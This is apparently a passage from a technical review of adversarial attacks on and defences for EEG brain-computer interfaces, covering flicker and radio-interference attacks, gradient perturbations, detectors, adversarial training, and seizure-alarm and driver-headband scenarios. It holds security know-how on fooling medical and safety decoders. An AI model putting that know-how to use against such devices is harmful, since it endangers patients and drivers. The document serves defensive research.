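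An attack's success probably also depends on the interface. One distant transmitter can supply a rhythm, which may be enough to fool an SSVEP speller or a meditation app, but it could not easily produce the left-right difference that a motor-imagery decoder relies on. The attacks that succeeded in *Brain-Hack* may therefore not work against EEGNet on motor imagery.

### Changing what the user sees

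*Adversarial Stimuli* describes an attack that changes what the user sees, without adding anything to the recording. Seven people wore a 14-channel Emotiv EPOC X and played the video game Pong by motor imagery. They imagined throwing a ball with the right hand to move the paddle up and kicking one with the right leg to move the paddle down. In the attack condition, the paddle and ball flickered at random intervals, as if someone had tampered with the game.

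In a warm-up, the ball stayed still and players had 15 seconds to move the paddle in a stated direction, for up to 12 points. In the full game, they scored a point for each ball they hit, and play ended after three minutes or once they had missed more than five balls.

| | Average score, normal | Average score, flicker |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| Full game | 17.1 | 8.0 |

The paper reports an average of 3.17 for the warm-up with flicker, but the seven individual scores average 3.71. Every player did worse with the flicker in both settings. In the full game, the smallest drop was from 14 points to 10 and the largest was from 24 to 7.

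The paper's main p-value, 0.0003, means a difference this large would be very unlikely if the flicker had no effect. But the calculation pools both settings, so it counts each of the seven players twice, as if there had been 14. The full game alone gives p = 0.0013, which is still strong for seven people. A bigger concern is that the paper doesn't mention varying the order of the conditions. If everyone played the normal version first, fatigue could explain some of the drop.

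It is also hard to tell how much of the drop came from the decoder. A flickering ball is harder to follow, so people might have scored lower even with an ordinary keyboard, but the researchers didn't test this. Scores also fell by about 40% in the warm-up, which is better evidence about the decoder because there was no moving ball to follow.

The EEG showed that the brain's 8–12 Hz rhythms became weaker during the flicker, which may have obscured the similar weakening that imagined movement causes. The researchers offer this only as a possible contributing cause. They found no increase in activity at the flicker's own frequency, although an SSVEP speller relies on such an increase.

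They also conclude that the attack works better under stress, because scores fell by a larger share in the timed game. However, they divided the warm-up losses by the maximum score of 12 and the full-game losses by each player's normal score. Dividing both by each player's normal score gives an average loss of 41% in the warm-up and 51% in the full game. With seven players, that difference falls just short of the paper's threshold for significance.

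An attack through the senses does not need to send a signal through the scalp, because the user's own brain produces the altered EEG. But the user can see the flicker, and the attacker has little control over the outcome. In this experiment, the flicker made the user's control of the paddle worse but did not steer it in a chosen direction.

### Real but crude, or fitted but simulated

Hardware experiments have shown that interference can get into a headset, but so far they have injected only tones, square waves and band-limited noise. Gradient attacks use optimised perturbations that can push a decoder towards a chosen answer at a small fraction of the EEG's amplitude, but nearly all the published tests added these perturbations digitally to stored recordings.

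The usual criteria for a practical attack do not include whether the signal can be physically delivered. In their 2021 review, Wu and colleagues called the backdoor pulse the most practical attack to date because it overcomes the constraints on timing and channels, although its designers had tested it only in software.

It is doubtful that an injected signal could reproduce an optimised perturbation precisely enough. Such a perturbation depends on its exact shape and on how it varies across the electrodes, and the amplifier's distortion and the position of the leads alter both. Strength is probably not an obstacle, because the signals in *Brain-Hack* could drown out the user's EEG. The frequencies are also compatible, since the theta noise that Hossen and colleagues got into a recording lies in the same band as Liu and colleagues' universal perturbation for the P300.

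An experiment that combined the two would first have to compare the waveform the attacker designed with the one each electrode recorded. A scalp model can't replace this measurement, because the interference enters through the leads. The comparison would also have to continue while the wearer moves, since moving a lead changes how much interference it picks up.

The altered signal would then have to reach the decoder along with real EEG, at its natural strength. Researchers could begin with a conductive model of a head that plays back recorded EEG, which would let them repeat the same trial with and without the attack. After that, they would need to test volunteers using a harmless interface on more than one day.

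The most informative control would be a crude signal sent through the same equipment, with the same strength at the electrodes. Random noise is a weak baseline for a gradient attack in software because it usually has little effect. It is a much stronger baseline in hardware, where theta noise alone made two of the six seizure detectors label everything a seizure. A fitted signal would have to do something that noise can't, such as hiding a seizure, producing a chosen class, or succeeding at a tenth of the strength. If it couldn't, the headset's sensitivity to interference would matter far more against this kind of attacker than the decoder's sensitivity to gradient attacks.

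No experiment of this kind appears to have been published between 2024 and late 2026. Work on optimised attacks from those years used only recorded data. *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (December 2024) used three existing data sets, and Chowdhury and Hossain (June 2026) used two. In July 2026, Bagley and colleagues wrote that an attacker could compute a universal perturbation once and inject it continuously where the signal is acquired. They cite separate studies for the perturbation and the injection, but none that combines the two.

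## Choosing and testing defences

A maker has to match each defence to the attacker's point of entry. For example, encrypting the link between a headset and a phone doesn't stop a false signal introduced at the electrodes, because the headset encrypts that signal along with the real EEG.

| Where it acts | Defence | Main threat | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes and leads | Shielding, interference sensors | Radio interference | Flicker on a screen; a wearer who touches the electrodes |
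| Headset and link | Signed firmware, authenticated packets | Tampered firmware, data altered in transit | Signals added before digitisation |
| Phone | Isolated software | Malicious apps | EEG altered before it reached the phone |
| Before the decoder | Detector of altered trials | Attacks like those the detector trained on | New kinds of attack |
| Decoder | Adversarial training | Small perturbations from any source | Large signals, backdoors |

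### Shielding and interference sensors

To counter fault injection, Bagley and colleagues recommend physical shielding and sensors that halt a device when its power, clock or electromagnetic surroundings become abnormal. Shielding should also weaken radio signals that imitate EEG. In the amplifier equation from the hardware experiments, the false brain wave comes from the squared term, so it shrinks with the square of the voltage that the leads pick up. A shield that cuts this voltage to a tenth would therefore cut the false wave to a hundredth, but it would cut interference sent directly at brain frequencies only to a tenth. The shield has to stop where the electrodes meet the skin, and the wearer's body can act as an antenna, so a maker needs to measure the benefit on a headset that someone is wearing.

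A spare lead that doesn't touch the skin could help detect an attack, since it would pick up a transmitter's signal but very little EEG. Halting the device when an attack is detected is reasonable in a meditation app, but in a seizure alarm it would give an attacker an easy way to silence the alarm.

### Protecting the link and the software

To protect data in transit, the headset can add a message authentication code to each packet, a short tag computed from the data and a secret key. The phone recomputes the tag and rejects the packet if the two differ. If the calculation includes a packet counter, the phone can also detect replayed data. Bagley and colleagues recommend giving each device a unique credential at the factory, or deriving a key from tiny manufacturing variations in its chip, so that the device can prove its identity when it connects. They also recommend that devices accept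 only firmware signed by a verified party.

*A Cybersecure P300-Based Brain-to-Computer Interface against Noise-Based and Fake P300 Cyberattacks* (Mezzina, Annese and De Venuto, 2021) describes a check designed specifically for EEG. The simulated attacker sits between the headset and the decoder and replaces 28% of the trials with either real EEG with added noise or fake P300 responses. The attacker makes the fakes by averaging other people's recordings, smoothing the result and scaling it to a believable size. The fakes lowered the decoders' accuracy by only 3 to 7 points, but the decoders had no way to recognise them.

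In the proposed defence, the headset and the receiver share a random number generator, which picks four channels for each transmission. The headset sends one of them unchanged and also hides it in mixtures on two others. The receiver recalculates the unchanged channel from the mixtures, and a mismatch means somebody has altered the data. In a simulation of 144 million forged trials, the check rejected 99.996% and accepted 6,112.

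An attacker would do about as well by guessing. The headset's 14 channels can fill four places in 14 × 13 × 12 × 11 = 24,024 ways, so about 6,000 of the forged trials would pass by chance. A four-channel headband has only 24 arrangements, so roughly one forged trial in 24 would pass. By comparison, a guess at a 32-bit authentication tag succeeds about once in four billion attempts. Mezzina and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for genuine trials, which might fail the check because of lost packets or rounding.

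On the phone or hub, the risk is software that reads or changes EEG without permission. The Argus system, from *Enhancing the Security & Privacy of Wearable Brain-Computer Interfaces*, uses information flow control, tracking sensitive data as it moves between programs and blocking forbidden transfers. It runs on Linux with ARM processors, adds less than 15% to memory use and running time, and restricted the attacks that its designers had built against real headsets. But software isolation also depends on the processor. Bagley and colleagues argue that choosing a chip is a security decision, because the Spectre and Meltdown flaws let one program read another's memory.

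### Detecting altered trials

A detector can examine each trial before the device acts on it. Chen and Wu, in *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, adapted three methods from image recognition:

- *Uncertainty* runs the decoder repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much its answers vary.
- *Local dimension* looks at the distances from a trial to its nearest neighbours, which tend to follow a different pattern for altered trials.
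- *Class distance* measures how far a trial lies from the nearest class average, allowing for the normal spread.

The table shows how well each detector separated altered from clean motor-imagery trials when EEGNet was the decoder. The scores are areas under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the decoder misclassify a trial.

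| Attack | Uncertainty | Local dimension | Class distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| PGD | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Black-box, EEGNet substitute | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Black-box, ShallowCNN substitute | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.53 |

The detectors did worst on Carlini–Wagner attacks, which a careful attacker would prefer because their perturbations had about a twentieth of FGSM's energy norm and still fooled EEGNet every time. Detectors trained on FGSM did well against PGD, a closely related attack, but often failed on Carlini–Wagner. In one test on the error response, the uncertainty detector scored 0.23, which means it usually rated altered trials as more normal than clean ones.

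The study gives no false-alarm rates, and a detector with a large area under the ROC curve can still have a poor one. Suppose the detector's scores for clean and altered trials follow two bell curves of equal width. If the maker allows false alarms on 1% of clean trials, a detector with an area of 0.95 catches half of the altered trials, and one with an area of 0.72 catches about 7%. A decoder that reads one two-second trial after another makes 1,800 decisions an hour, so even a 1% rate produces 18 false alarms an hour.

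### Adversarial training

The other approach is to make the decoder itself harder to fool. Adversarial training solves

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta(c,t)|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, in which FGSM or PGD searches for the perturbation of each training trial that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered trials with their true labels. These steps alternate, so the attack adapts as the decoder changes.

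A linear decoder shows why this can reduce accuracy. The worst perturbation lowers its score for the correct class by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which accounted for the whole drop from 0.3 to −0.2 in the earlier toy decoder. Training therefore favours small weights and discards weakly informative inputs, which carry much of the useful information in EEG.

Chen, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Alignment-Based Adversarial Training (ABAT) for Improving the Robustness and Accuracy*, blame part of this cost on differences between recording sessions. Electrode contact and the user's state change from day to day, so a decoder may keep a safe distance from the first session's trials while the second session's trials fall right next to its decision boundary. Their method has four steps:

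1. For each session, compute $\bar R=\frac1N\sum_n X_nX_n^{\mathsf T}$ from its $N$ trials. This table records how strong each channel is and how the channels vary together.
2. Replace every trial $X_n$ with $\bar R^{-1/2}X_n$. The average table then becomes the identity matrix in every session.
3. Pool the aligned trials and train adversarially on them.
4. Align each new session by its own average before decoding. On a live device, update the average as trials arrive.

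None of this needs the new session's labels. The tests covered three motor-imagery data sets, with two, four and six classes, and two data sets of responses to target stimuli. The five data sets included 97 people in total if nobody took part twice. The table gives EEGNet's balanced accuracy in percent on the four-class data, where the researchers trained it on one day's session and tested it on another's. The attack was AutoAttack, with budgets expressed as shares of the signal's standard deviation.

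| Training | Clean | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.8 | 35.6 | 7.3 | 0.9 |
| Adversarial only, budget 0.01 | 56.0 | 48.3 | 33.7 | 21.0 |
| Alignment only | 69.8 | 57.5 | 34.5 | 18.5 |
| ABAT, budget 0.01 | 73.3 | 66.8 | 51.1 | 36.3 |
| ABAT, budget 0.05 | 67.5 | 64.7 | 59.2 | 53.0 |

Adversarial training alone lowered clean accuracy by about five points, while ABAT raised it by up to 12.5 points. Alignment accounts for most of that gain, but it isn't a reliable defence by itself. On the P300 data, alignment alone raised EEGNet's clean accuracy from 61.4% to 67.2% but lowered its accuracy under the strongest attack from 43.9% to 38.7%. ABAT with a perturbation budget of 0.03 scored 70.3% clean and 56.9% under the same attack. The FGSM version of ABAT needs less computation than the PGD version and did about as well overall.

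Wu's *Revisiting Euclidean Alignment for Transfer Learning in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025) calls alignment essential for both accuracy and robustness, and reports that augmenting the training data improves both further. But the gain in clean accuracy may not carry over to new users. Jia and colleagues aligned the data for every method they compared and tested each method on people whose data it hadn't been trained on. In these tests, adversarial training with FGSM lowered EEGNet's clean accuracy on four of five data sets, from 38.9% to 29.3% in the worst case.

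### Two networks from 2026

Jia and colleagues' method, SAFE, is meant for new users who provide no calibration data. It uses *federated* training, in which each participant's device trains a copy of EEGNet on that person's EEG and sends only the network weights to a central server, which averages them. SAFE also normalises the network's internal signals using the current batch of trials instead of fixed averages, trains on FGSM-altered trials, and perturbs the network's weights during training so that small changes to them do little harm. The table shows, in percent, what the parts contribute on six-class motor imagery, where chance is about 17%.

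| Parts used | Clean | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5 | 10.3 | 26.2 |
| Normalisation | 42.3 | 12.9 | 40.9 |
| Adversarial training | 26.1 | 20.3 | 25.5 |
| Both | 40.7 | 25.0 | 40.1 |
| Both, plus weight perturbation | 41.9 | 27.8 | 41.3 |

On all five data sets, SAFE's clean accuracy was 0.6 to 3.0 points higher than that of ordinary training on pooled data, which is a good result for a method that also keeps users' EEG private and resists attacks.

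The black-box column needs more caution. Normalisation alone produced nearly all of the black-box improvement but barely helped against white-box attacks. It may have just made the decoder's answers less useful to an attacker who relies on queries, since each answer now depends on the other trials in the batch. The decoder itself may not be much harder to fool. The tests used batches of eight, so a headset that decides one trial at a time would have to wait for eight trials or reuse old ones. Federated training also prevents the server from inspecting the EEG for a backdoor pulse, and Jia and colleagues tested only evasion attacks.

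Chowdhury and Hossain claim robustness for a "lightweight" network that reads EEG as pictures of frequency over time. Its accuracy fell from 88.2% to 73.0% in one FGSM test, a smaller drop than EEGNet's. Its other scores under attack, 99.9% to 100%, come from the same columns as DeepConvNet's implausible results, so they are not evidence of robustness. The comparison also used the same preprocessing for EEGNet, although EEGNet's filters suit raw channels, which may explain its low clean accuracy. Chowdhury and Hossain tabulate results only for FGSM and leave adversarial training to future work.

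The network may not be light, either. If each of its two pooling steps halves the picture's width and height, its last layer alone has about 400,000 weights, while all of EEGNet has fewer than 2,000. The final system averages ten such networks.

### What fits on a headset

Adversarial training adds nothing to the decoder's size or running time, since all the extra work happens before the product ships. Alignment needs little computation or memory. Multiplying a 22-channel, 256-sample trial by a 22 × 22 matrix takes about 124,000 multiplications, compared with 1.4 million in EEGNet's first layer, and the matrix fits in 2 kilobytes. The device also has to update the matrix after each trial.

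Detectors are harder to fit on a wearable. If the uncertainty method runs a 5-millisecond decoder 20 times, each decision takes 100 milliseconds and uses about 20 times the energy. The local-dimension method compares each trial with a batch of about 100 others. Storing the 128 inputs to EEGNet's classifier for each of those trials takes 51 kilobytes, as much as the entire motor-imagery network that Wang and colleagues put on a wearable chip. Such a detector belongs on the phone, as does Argus, which needs Linux. Mezzina and colleagues' check added only 0.8 milliseconds on a laptop, in a processing chain that takes 600 milliseconds to acquire the EEG.

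Makers often shrink a decoder to save power, by deleting small weights (pruning) or storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 32. In *AERIAL*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) tested whether this also changes its robustness. With a budget of 0.005, PGD lowered the accuracy of the full EEGNet from 57.4% to 22.8%. The 8-bit versions and one with half its weights removed ended up between 22.5% and 23.6%, so compression had little effect on robustness. Compression also didn't always save time. On a small Nvidia computer, the 8-bit EEGNet took about twice as long per decision, because some of its operations still ran at full precision and the data needed converting. A different network ran 26% faster and used 21% less power when compressed.

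### How defence tests mislead

A defence can pass a test because the attack never tried to get around it. Chen and Wu's detectors faced perturbations designed to fool only the decoder. An attacker who knows about the detector would maximise

$$L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-\lambda D(x+\delta),$$

where $D$ is the detector's suspicion score and $\lambda$ sets how much avoiding it matters. The same principle applies to filters, alignment and batch normalisation: the attack has to compute its gradient through the whole system.

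Rounding to 8 bits turns the decoder's smooth functions into step functions, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, so a gradient attack may fail on a decoder that is still easy to fool. Rehman and Shafique attacked a version that passes a usable gradient through the rounding, with 20 steps from each of five random starting points. They then tested the 8-bit EEGNet on perturbations computed on the full-precision network. Its accuracy was 22.8% on these and 22.6% under the direct attack. A much lower accuracy on the transferred perturbations would have shown that the direct attack was failing to find effective ones.

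Which of two defences looks better can depend on the strength of the attack used to test them. In the ABAT results, the version trained with a budget of 0.01 scores two points higher than the one trained with 0.05 under the weakest attack, but nearly 17 points lower under the strongest.

Random noise is a necessary control but a poor substitute for an attack, because testing with noise alone can miss weaknesses. *Enhancing motor-imagery BCI robustness for edge computing applications* (2026) describes a version of EEGNet, cut down for battery-powered microcontrollers, that resisted noise well but lost accuracy when the researchers disturbed patches of the signal. Training with noise didn't fix this, but training with disturbed patches improved resistance to them by over 15%.

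A decoder can also appear robust because it has stopped working. When Rehman and Shafique removed 70% of EEGNet's weights, its clean accuracy fell to 26.0%, about chance for four classes. Its accuracy under attack was 24.0%, the highest of all their EEGNet versions. Ranking the versions by accuracy under attack, or by how little accuracy they lost, would have put this one first.

### The missing physical tests

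None of these defence studies used a model of the scalp to limit the attacker. The tests of ABAT, SAFE and the detectors used attacks that can set every channel separately, and Rehman and Shafique explicitly exclude physical attacks from their scope. Mezzina and colleagues' fake P300s are smooth, but they enter through the link.

An unconstrained attack is a worst case only for physical attacks of the same size. The largest perturbation in ABAT's tests was 0.05 standard deviations, but the radio interference that Hossen and colleagues added to seizure recordings was about as large as the EEG, so ABAT's scores provide no evidence about signals that strong.

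Chen, Wang and Wu added their perturbations after alignment, which complicates even the comparison of small signals. If the signals at two neighbouring electrodes each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, alignment multiplies a pattern that is equal at both electrodes by 0.73 and one that is opposite at the two by 3.2. A budget of 0.05 after alignment therefore corresponds to 0.07 at the electrodes for the equal pattern but only 0.016 for the opposite one. Volume conduction makes opposite patterns hard to produce, but alignment amplifies any that reach the electrodes. A tester should add the perturbation at the electrodes and let the system align it.

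The same model could go into training. Replacing the inner maximum with a search over source signals $u$ gives

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_A\Big[\max_{|u|\le s} L(\theta,x+TAu,y)\Big],$$

where $A$ is the mixing matrix, $T$ the reference and $s$ the strongest source the attacker could have. The decoder would then spend its limited capacity on perturbations that could actually arrive, which might cost less clean accuracy at a given strength.

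### A seizure alarm

In the earlier threat statement, the attacker targeting the home seizure alarm has broken the Bluetooth encryption and can change packets. The best defence is an authentication code that the headset computes with a separate key, because it lets the phone reject any altered packet, however small the change. The headset could also keep its own copy of the EEG. If that copy differs from the one the neurologist reads, somebody changed the data on the way. The copy would take about 520 megabytes a day for eight channels at 250 samples per second and three bytes per sample.

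Adversarial training is worth trying as a second layer because it adds no computation when the device is in use. The maker should keep it only if, on clean recordings, the decoder misses no more seizures and raises no more false alarms than it did without the training. A statistical detector is a poor trigger for an alarm at home because, with one decision every five seconds, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 173 false alerts a day. It could instead mark stretches of the recording for the neurologist to review.

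What the device does with a suspect signal matters as much as detecting it. For a speller, Mezzina and colleagues label any doubtful trial "non-P300" and warn the user, which prevents wrong letters but lowered the share of real P300s found by 10.9 percentage points. A missed flash only slows the user down. In a seizure alarm, defaulting to "no seizure" would let an attacker hide a real seizure, while defaulting to "seizure" would let them exhaust the family with false alarms. The device needs a third output, "monitoring interrupted", with its own sound after perhaps ten seconds of rejected packets or lost contact, so that someone checks on the patient. An attacker could still jam the link, but doing so would trigger this sound.

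### An alertness headband

The alertness headband is harder to defend because the attacker is the driver wearing it. An authenticated link would deliver the driver's false signal intact, and neither Argus nor shielding would help. If the same headband only guided meditation, the wearer would have no reason to cheat, and the maker could reasonably put link encryption and app permissions first.

For the delivery firm, the maker should begin with crude tests, such as clenching the jaw, pressing on an electrode, or adding slow noise as large as the EEG. If these turn "drowsy" into "alert", there is no point in measuring resistance to PGD yet. Training on such disturbances may help, as it did with patches. It would probably help more to check the alertness score against a second source of evidence, which in a van could be steering or a camera. Mezzina and colleagues cite brain-controlled wheelchairs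 that use cameras and proximity sensors in this way to catch dangerous commands.

When the signal is doubtful, the app should report "no reading". Counting that as "alert" would give a tired driver a reason to loosen an electrode, and counting it as "drowsy" would penalise drivers for bad contacts. The firm should rely on the second measure until the driver can stop and refit the headband.
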